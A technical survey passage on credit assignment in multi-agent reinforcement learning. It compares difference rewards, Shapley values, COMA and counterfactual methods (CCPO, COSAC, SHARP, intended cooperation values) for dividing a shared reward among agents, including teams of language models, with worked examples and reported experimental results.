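Dividing a shared reward by action estimates what each agent caused, which may differ from what each agent originally received. *COSAC* (2026) fits the team's reward with a sum of terms, one for each agent's action. Applied to 5·a1 + a2, this regression would assign 5 to agent 1's action and 1 to agent 2's in both games. These amounts match what each agent originally received in game B but not in game A, where agent 2 received 3 of the 5 that agent 1 caused.

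Some rewards can't be divided by agent. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025) defines "reward entanglement" as the smallest possible error when approximating the team's reward with a sum of local rewards. For 5·a1 + a2, the error is zero. In the matching game, if both agents choose their actions by coin toss, the best such approximation is a constant 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for every joint action.

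Le and Ta argue that if individual rewards exist, it is inefficient to add them up and then try to recover the parts. They use the individual rewards directly, together with a dependence graph that shows which agents can affect which others' next states. In ordinary training on the total reward, an agent's action gets credit for every reward that any agent collects afterwards. With the graph, agent j's action gets credit for agent i's rewards only from the time its effects could first have reached i.

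Suppose robot 1 can affect robot 2's state one step later, robot 2 can in turn affect robot 3's, and robot 4 is in another building. Robot 1's action gets credit for robot 1's rewards from the present step onward, robot 2's from the next step, robot 3's from the step after that, and robot 4's never. Le and Ta prove that leaving out the other rewards doesn't change the average update if the graph is correct. Robot 1's action could not have affected those rewards, so they only add noise. For ten agents that never interact, their upper bound on the number of samples needed is a tenth of the bound for training on the total. If every agent can immediately affect every other, the method saves no samples.

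When the graph is unknown, the method estimates it from behaviour. One model predicts agent j's action from j's own state, and another also uses agent i's state before and after the action. If the second model's uncertainty is less than 90% of the first's, the method draws a link from j to i. The links are based on influence on states, which reward sharing cannot erase. The separate rewards show how much that influence was worth.

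Le and Ta tested the estimated graphs on six foraging tasks in which agents collect food and sometimes need each other's help. They used two standard algorithms. IPPO trains each agent independently, while MAPPO uses a critic with information about the whole team. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results:

| Algorithm | Own rewards only | Total reward | Own rewards combined through the graph |
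|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

In tests with MAPPO, the estimated graph did almost as well as one the researchers built by linking nearby agents, based on their knowledge of the game. But in SMAClite, a set of simulated battles, the estimated graph brought no improvement. Le and Ta point out that their method assumes each agent can tell from its own local state which other agents may affect it. The method can also miss influence that depends more on where an agent is than on what it does.

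*Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* keeps the rewards separate for a similar reason. If the team's reward is the average over 100 agents, an action that changes one agent's reward by 3 changes the average by only 0.03, so a critic trained on the average is unlikely to detect it. The method divides each agent's reward equally among the agents that can directly affect it, and repeats the division along the graph for later rewards.

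For a single step without discounting, agent 1 in game A gets credit for its own reward and half of agent 2's, or 3.5·a1 + 0.5·a2. Agent 2 gets credit for the other half of its own reward, 1.5·a1 + 0.5·a2. In game B, each agent gets credit only for its own reward. The credits add up to 5·a1 + a2 in both games, but the separate rewards and the graph keep the games distinct. The credit is divided equally by rule, so it doesn't measure influence. In game A, agent 1 has 75% of the influence on agent 2's reward but gets credit for half of it. The method improved average reward by up to 11% over critics trained on the total or on simpler local sums, but it assumes the graph never changes.

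Engineers can also keep the rewards separate for measurement while training the agents on a common goal. Pieroth and colleagues did this in one of their tests with randomly generated environments. The agents learned their policies with an algorithm for fully cooperative teams, while separate critics learned each agent's action values from that agent's own rewards. The impact matrix could still show which agents affected which others.

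This remedy requires individual rewards to exist. In the systems that Ben-Gal and Tong study, the language models produce one final answer and receive one reward for it, so there are no separate rewards to record.

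## Recovering individual contributions from a shared reward

We can estimate how much of a team's shared reward depended on one agent by comparing it with what the team would have earned without that agent's contribution. The two tasks from the previous section each have a shared reward of 1, but either of the two agents can do the first task alone, while the second needs both. If agent 1 drops out, the team still earns 1 in the first task but nothing in the second.

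"Without the agent" can mean that we delete the agent, give it a default action, or replace its action with one it would typically have chosen. We also have to decide whether its teammates repeat what they did or respond to the change.

### Difference rewards, COMA and the Shapley value

The difference reward is the team's result minus the result with one agent removed or replaced by a default. Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer (2025), in *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic*, write it as

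D_i = G(T) − G(T_−i)

where G is the team's reward, T is the record of everyone's states and actions, and T_−i is the same record without agent i. To use it, we must be able to work out what the team would have earned from the shortened record.

A second approach keeps the agent and compares its action with its average behaviour. *COSAC* traces the idea to Wolpert and Tumer, who called it aristocrat utility in 2001. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues used a learned version in COMA:

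advantage_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_(a_i′) π_i(a_i′) · Q(s, a_i′, a_others)

COMA measures each agent's contribution with the same value influence that the Reciprocators used, applied to the team's action value. It needs a critic that is accurate even for joint actions the team rarely tries.

The Shapley value also considers smaller teams. Let v(S) be what a group S would earn by itself. With n agents, agent i's Shapley value is

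φ_i = Σ_(S without i) [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before agent i. The second is what agent i adds when it joins them. With two agents there are only two orders, so the Shapley value is the average of what agent 1 adds by joining first and by joining second:

| Task | Agent 1 joins first | Agent 1 joins second (difference reward) | Shapley value |
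|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent is enough | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both agents are needed | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Agent 2 gets the same numbers. The difference reward shows whether we could spare one agent while keeping the other. It doesn't divide up the reward, since the two agents' difference rewards add up to 0 in the first task and 2 in the second. Nor do two zeros mean that we could spare both agents. Shapley values always add up to the team's result, so they are suited to sharing a payment. But each agent's Shapley value is ½ in both tasks, so Shapley values can't distinguish a backup from a bottleneck.

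COMA's advantage is useful instead for identifying which of an agent's actions do better than its average. Like value influence, it averages to zero over the agent's own choices, so adding up advantages can't measure how much the agent contributed overall.

The difference reward and the Shapley value differ even more when agents have unequal roles. If a job needs a planner and either of two workers, the difference rewards are 1 for the planner and 0 for each worker. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the planner and 1/6 for each worker, because a worker adds value only if it joins after the planner and before the other worker.

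*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares ways to reward a group of language-model agents in a run where members 1 and 2 report the same finding and member 3 makes only wrong claims. Rewarding each member for its own success gives members 1 and 2 the full reward each for the same finding. Giving every member the team reward means member 3 gets as much as the others. Shapley credit splits the reward for the finding between members 1 and 2 and penalizes each member for its own wrong claims, and the individual rewards add up to the team reward.

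Exact Shapley values require the value of every possible group, or 1,024 groups for ten agents, so researchers usually approximate them by sampling a few orders in which agents could join. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared such an approximation with difference rewards, which need only one counterfactual per agent, in teams of language models. Shapley credit put the correct answer first or in the top three less often than difference rewards did, though the two did about equally well for the top ten. The study attributes the gap to averaging over many groups, which rewards agents for steadily building consensus and dilutes the credit for a decisive step. It also reports that Shapley estimates are noisy unless researchers sample many orders, which may account for some of the gap.

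### Why one number per agent is not enough

Suppose we want to give each agent one number so that every group's value is the sum of its members' numbers. Each agent's number must then equal what it would earn alone, which is 1 in the first task and 0 in the second. The two agents' numbers would sum to 2 in the first task and 0 in the second, but the pair earns 1 in both. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that such numbers exist only if the agents never interact, meaning that each agent adds the same amount whoever is already there. Shapley values are consistent with this result because they add up to the group's value only for the whole team, not for every smaller group.

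Alternatively, an agent's contribution can depend on which agents are already present. Ben-Gal and Tong show that if the contributions must add up to the group's value in every joining order, then agent i's contribution to a group S must be v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The difference reward is then agent i's contribution to the rest of the team, and the Shapley value is an average of agent i's contributions to groups of every size.

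A game described by midco, a writer on the forum LessWrong, shows why the group matters. Every player tosses a coin, and they all win 1 if the number of heads is odd. The measure midco uses is how much one action changes the expected reward. Learning how one player's coin landed leaves the chance of winning at ½, so this measure is zero for everyone. midco suspects that it is analogous to the Shapley value, but the two differ in this game. Suppose there are three players, they win, and we look at their coins one at a time. The first two coins leave the chance at ½, and the last raises it to 1. Averaged over all orders, each player gets a third of that increase, or 1/6.

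### Redrawing an output or removing an agent

In the coin game, we kept every player and just hid some of the coins. Ben-Gal and Tong call this approach retention. For each agent outside the group, they average over the outputs its policy might have produced. Their other approach, removal, deletes those agents and runs the rest of the system.

They illustrate removal with two language models that answer the same question. A router submits agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1. Write R1 and R2 for what each answer would earn. Without agent 1, the router always submits agent 2's answer, so agent 1's contribution by removal is

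0.8·R1 + 0.2·R2 − R2 = 0.8·(R1 − R2)

For retention, we keep agent 2's answer and redraw agent 1's. If agent 1 answers half of such questions correctly and the router's probabilities stay the same, agent 1's contribution is 0.8·(R1 − 0.5).

| Who is correct | Expected team reward | Agent 1's pay if only the selected agent earns | Contribution by removal | Contribution by redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
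| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Removing agent 1 measures whether the system was better off with it on this question, while redrawing its answer measures whether it answered better than it usually does. Redrawing works for any system, but removal works only if the system still runs without the agent, and a chain of planner, solver and critic may not.

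The third column shows the danger of rewarding only the selected agent. When both answers are correct, agent 1 receives 0.8, although the team would have received the same reward with agent 2's answer. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains each agent to maximize its own reward from being selected, even if its answer displaces a better one. In eight small systems where they could calculate the updates exactly, teams trained this way always ended up worse than teams trained on the shared reward.

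### A valid signal can only reduce noise

Training on the shared reward already pushes each agent in the right direction on average. Suppose the team earns x on average when agent 1 plays 1, and y when it plays 0. If agent 1 plays 1 with probability p, the expected reward is p·x + (1 − p)·y, which changes with p at a rate of x − y. Subtracting the same baseline b from both rewards leaves this rate at (x − b) − (y − b) = x − y, so the expected update stays the same as long as the baseline doesn't depend on agent 1's output.

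Contributions measured by redrawing always meet this condition. Those measured by removal are certain to meet it only when we compare the full team with the team minus one agent. With smaller groups they can fail, as in the task that either agent can do. Agent 1 on its own adds 1 by acting, so a signal based on that contribution would push it to act just as strongly even if agent 2 nearly always did the job.

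A contribution signal that meets the condition can therefore improve on the shared reward only by reducing noise, not by giving training a better direction. If ten agents each add 0 or 1 to the reward by coin toss, the total has a variance of 2.5, and only 0.25 of that comes from agent 1. Subtracting the other agents' contributions removes 90% of the variance from agent 1's signal.

Ben-Gal and Tong split the noise in an agent's updates into three parts: a minimum that no baseline can remove, a part that depends on how far the chosen baseline is from the best one, and the noise in the estimate itself. A faithful estimate of an agent's contribution can therefore be a worse training signal than the shared reward if the estimate is noisy enough.

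They found this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Three agents based on the small language model Llama-3.2-3B each answered every problem, and a router picked one answer for grading. To estimate what the ungraded answers would have earned, the removal signal divides by the router's probability of picking them, so an answer that the router picks 1% of the time can get a weight of about 100 when the router picks it. The estimate also assumes that selection doesn't change an answer's expected reward. Early in training, the mean squared update with the removal signal was 1.9 times as large as with the shared reward. Later, when the router had become more confident, it was 15.4 times as large. The researchers also calculated the exact contribution by grading every answer separately. With that signal, the mean squared update was 0.37 times as large as with the shared reward, and with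 a hybrid signal that avoids the division, it was 0.73 times as large.

### Three agents and nine

The hybrid signal's lower noise did not improve training with three agents. Over seven runs of 500 updates, accuracy on the test problems rose by 3.3 percentage points with the hybrid signal, 3.4 with the removal estimate and 4.6 with the shared reward. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

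The researchers expected more from larger teams, where each agent's signal is affected by the luck of more teammates. They built teams of nine, each with three untrained agents and two sets of three identical copies. In each set, one copy learned from the shared reward, one from a removal estimate, and one from the reward only when the router picked its answer. All three copies saw the same problems and rewards, so the team's luck affected them equally.

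Across three learning rates, the copy trained on the removal estimate beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). At the highest rate, four of the ten shared-reward copies ended more than five points below their untrained accuracy, and none of the removal copies did. When each signal was used at its best rate, the removal copies gained 5.5 points more than the shared-reward copies, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.1 to 20 points.

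The two experiments differed in their routers as well as in team size. The three-agent test used a router that had learned to rate answers, while the nine-agent test used one that picked at random, so no agent could affect another's chance of selection. Random selection also keeps division by the selection probability harmless, because that probability is 1/9 for every answer. The nine-agent test supports the prediction that less noise speeds up learning, but it doesn't show that contribution signals help agents that compete for selection. The removal estimate also didn't clearly beat rewarding only the selected agent. It won 21 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.071), though the random router removes the bias that comes from rewarding only the selected agent.

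### Three methods for teams of language models

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) collected 84 works relevant to training such teams and found only one that explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages. Methods that assign credit to whole agents are more common, and three from 2026 construct the counterfactual in different ways.

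*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents CCPO, which trains a Thinker that writes reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. *COSAC* trains agents that act in a fixed order. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, which trains a planner and the workers it gives subtasks to.

| | CCPO | COSAC | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
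| Change | Remove the Thinker | Redraw one agent's output | Mask one worker |
| Held fixed | The question and the Solver's policy | Earlier agents' outputs and everyone's policy | The other agents' part of the run |
| Run again | The Solver, without the reasoning | That agent and all later ones | The outcome, without that worker |
| Extra cost | Generating and grading more answers | Generating more outputs, with no extra grading | One more outcome to score per worker |
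| Assumption beyond the shared reward | The Solver can answer alone | A fitted model can predict the reward | The others would have acted the same without that worker |

With CCPO, the Thinker's credit is positive if its reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, negative if it does the reverse, and zero if the Solver would have scored the same alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver learns from a mix of the team's score and the score it gets without the Thinker.

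With the training algorithm GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on the mathematics test MATH500 for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Across all five tests, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. The advantage nearly disappeared with another algorithm, GSPO. In ten comparisons with teams built from a single model, CCPO won four, tied three and lost three. Li and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not match the amount of computation, so the smaller gains are weak evidence. They also removed the Thinker after training, and accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they tested. The trained Solvers therefore use the Thinker's reasoning, but a Solver trained to work alone might not need it.

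*COSAC* gives an agent credit for its effect on later agents as well as its direct effect on the reward. Suppose agent 1 tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1, agent 2 copies that choice, and the reward equals agent 2's action. When agent 1 plays 1, the expected reward rises from ½ to 1, so agent 1 gets a credit of ½, all of it for its effect on agent 2. Agent 2 gets no credit because its policy allows only one response to agent 1's action.

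COSAC saves money by scoring its imagined continuations with a model fitted to the rewards already collected. C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State*, runs and grades real continuations, which adds 192 gradings for a batch of 12 runs with four agents and four continuations each. But COSAC's fitted model has to include the right interactions between actions. In a two-agent game where the reward depends on whether both actions are odd or both even, a model with one term per agent made COSAC learn more slowly than the shared reward did (average regret of 0.144 against 0.104). Adding terms for pairs of actions lowered the regret to 0.084.

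On ten science questions, teams of four agents trained with COSAC had 17% less regret than with the best rival method when the reward required a correct consensus. On ten programming tasks, a team made up of a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer had 61% less regret when trained with COSAC than with the shared reward. However, one task accounted for 81% of the programming gain, and the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051). Both results reflect how quickly the teams learned the questions and tasks they trained on. In 22 of the 30 programming runs, both methods reached the same final reward.

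SHARP takes its name from the Shapley value, but the credit it gives each worker is a difference reward: the score of the run minus its score with that worker masked. The planner gets a multiple of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. If two workers find the same fact, masking either one leaves the answer intact, so both get zero and the planner gets nothing for assigning the work. (All of them still receive a reward for a correct final answer.)

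Across four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, and the strongest method without individual credit averaged 30.81. The largest gain over that method was on MuSiQue, a test that requires several steps of reasoning. Accuracy there was 47.00 without individual credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only, and 50.76 with both. After training, 12.96% of the workers' subtasks had positive credit, 4.40% had negative credit, and the rest had zero. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of the zero-credit work may be redundant. But backups also get zero credit, so the team may still need some of that work.

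### The value of one player to another

All these methods produce a credit for each agent, without showing which teammates it affected. In 2001, Hausken and Mohr proposed a pairwise measure, the value of one player to another. Diaz, Paull and Tacchetti (2024), in *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience*, describe it as the change in one player's Shapley value when another is absent:

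φ(i, j) = Σ_(C with i and j) [ (n − |C|)! · (|C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ φ_j(C) − φ_j(C without i) ]

Here φ_j(C) is agent j's Shapley value when only the members of C take part. (The formula that Diaz and colleagues print lacks the first factorial sign, which would give the full team a weight of zero.)

In the task that either agent can do alone, agent 2's Shapley value is 1 without agent 1 and ½ with agent 1. This change of −½ has a weight of ½, so agent 1's value to agent 2 is −¼. In the task that needs both agents, agent 2's Shapley value rises from 0 to ½, so with the same weight, agent 1's value to agent 2 is +¼.

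| Task | Agent 1's value to itself | Agent 1's value to agent 2 | Total (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent is enough | ¾ | −¼ | ½ |
| Both agents are needed | ¼ | +¼ | ½ |

The total is the same in both tasks, but the sign of the pairwise entry now shows whether the agents are substitutes or need each other. Diaz and colleagues applied the measure to training material, treating each type of example or task as a player. When many pairs had negative values, algorithms that choose what a model should learn next failed to find a useful order.

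The measure can't show a one-way influence. In any group, agent 1's departure changes agent 2's Shapley value by as much as agent 2's departure changes agent 1's, so φ(1, 2) always equals φ(2, 1). The measure also doesn't recover the links that disappeared when we summed the rewards in games A and B. If an absent agent counts as playing 0, agent 1 is worth 5 alone, agent 2 is worth 1 alone, and the pair is worth 6. Because the pair is worth the sum of what the agents are worth alone, each agent's value to the other is zero in both games, even though agent 1 changed agent 2's original reward by 3 in game A.

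This calculation needs the value of every subgroup, in addition to the shared reward. Twenty agents can form more than a million subgroups, many of which have never worked together.

### Reading teammates' policies

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* avoids rewards altogether. It introduces Intended Cooperation Values (ICVs), which credit an agent for making its teammates more certain about what to do:

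1. Take a recorded state and joint action, and put the agents in a random order.
2. Carry out their actions one at a time in that order.
3. When agent i's action takes effect, compare the policies of the agents still to come before and after it.
4. Add up the changes in their certainty, and average over time steps and orders.

Certainty is the logarithm of the number of available actions minus the entropy of the policy. If a teammate was equally likely to choose any of four actions and is now equally likely to choose either of two, its certainty rises from 0 to 1 bit. The random order comes from the Shapley value, but the method doesn't test smaller teams. It calculates the change for each teammate before adding the changes up, so an analyst can also see who affected whom.

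The researchers tested ICVs on a foraging game with a shared reward, in which agents can pick up an apple only if enough of them stand next to it and load it together. In one example, when an agent moves to a spot below the apple, its teammates become more certain about where to go, and the learned estimates of everyone's return rise. Over 500 episodes, the agents' actions tended to increase their teammates' certainty and estimated returns. The actions also made the agents' policies less alike, which suggests that the agents were following different strategies despite having identical roles.

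These results depend on greater certainty meaning better prospects. In a game of tag, a predator that approaches its prey makes the prey more certain, because fleeing becomes the only sensible action, but lowers the prey's expected return. Predators did better when their teammates kept several options open. In simulated football, the effects on certainty and on estimated return also didn't always match. The researchers conclude that a change in certainty can signal either a good or a bad contribution, so an analyst needs another way to tell which.

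ICVs also require access to the policies and, as the researchers define them, a full view of the state. They treat simultaneous actions as sequential, which may be wrong if the actions combine, as when two agents push the same box. ICVs detect only influence on behaviour, so they would miss agent 1's effect on agent 2's reward in game A.

### Crediting an agent for those it influenced

Gonzalez and colleagues consider a rover that has to reach a target it can't detect. A drone can detect the target and lead the rover there, but the team's reward depends only on how close the rover gets. If we delete the drone from the record and leave the rover's path unchanged, the reward stays the same, so the drone's difference reward is zero.

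The indirect difference reward removes agent i together with the teammates it influenced, a set called F_i:

D_i = G(T) − G(T_−F_i)

If F_i contains both the drone and the rover, removing them leaves no reward, so the drone gets credit for the whole result. The method needs a rule for deciding who influenced whom. Earlier versions counted any teammate within a certain distance. Gonzalez and colleagues propose using the social influence measure of Jaques and colleagues instead, and adding a teammate to F_i when the measure exceeds a threshold.

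The researchers haven't yet trained agents with that rule. Their preliminary test used a drone and a rover already trained with the distance rule. In 50 runs with the target in random places, the drone led the rover to it every time. When they repeated the runs with the drone frozen in place, the rover stayed near the start and moved between only four positions. The drone clearly influenced the rover, but the test doesn't show that the proposed measure would detect that influence during training, or that the resulting credit would help.

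The credit can also reward an agent for harming the team's result. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that it rewards only influence that improves the result, and that any method of choosing F_i will do as long as the set includes agent i. Their proof treats the reward after removing F_i as independent of agent i's actions, but those actions can change which agents are in F_i. Suppose the rover would earn 1 if the drone kept away, and interference by the drone lowers this to 0.6. If the drone keeps away, F_i contains only the drone, so its credit is 1 − 1 = 0. If it interferes, F_i also contains the rover, so the drone's credit rises to 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 even though the team's reward has fallen.

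We could instead rerun the episode with the drone frozen from the start and the rover free to respond. If the drone had interfered, its credit would then be 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. If it had led a rover that would otherwise have stayed near the start, its credit would be close to the full reward. Gonzalez and colleagues avoid such reruns when calculating the reward because they believe reruns would break the alignment between the drone's reward and the team's. But the rerun's result doesn't depend on what the drone did in the original episode, so it meets Ben-Gal and Tong's condition for a valid baseline. This method requires a simulator and at least one extra run for each agent.
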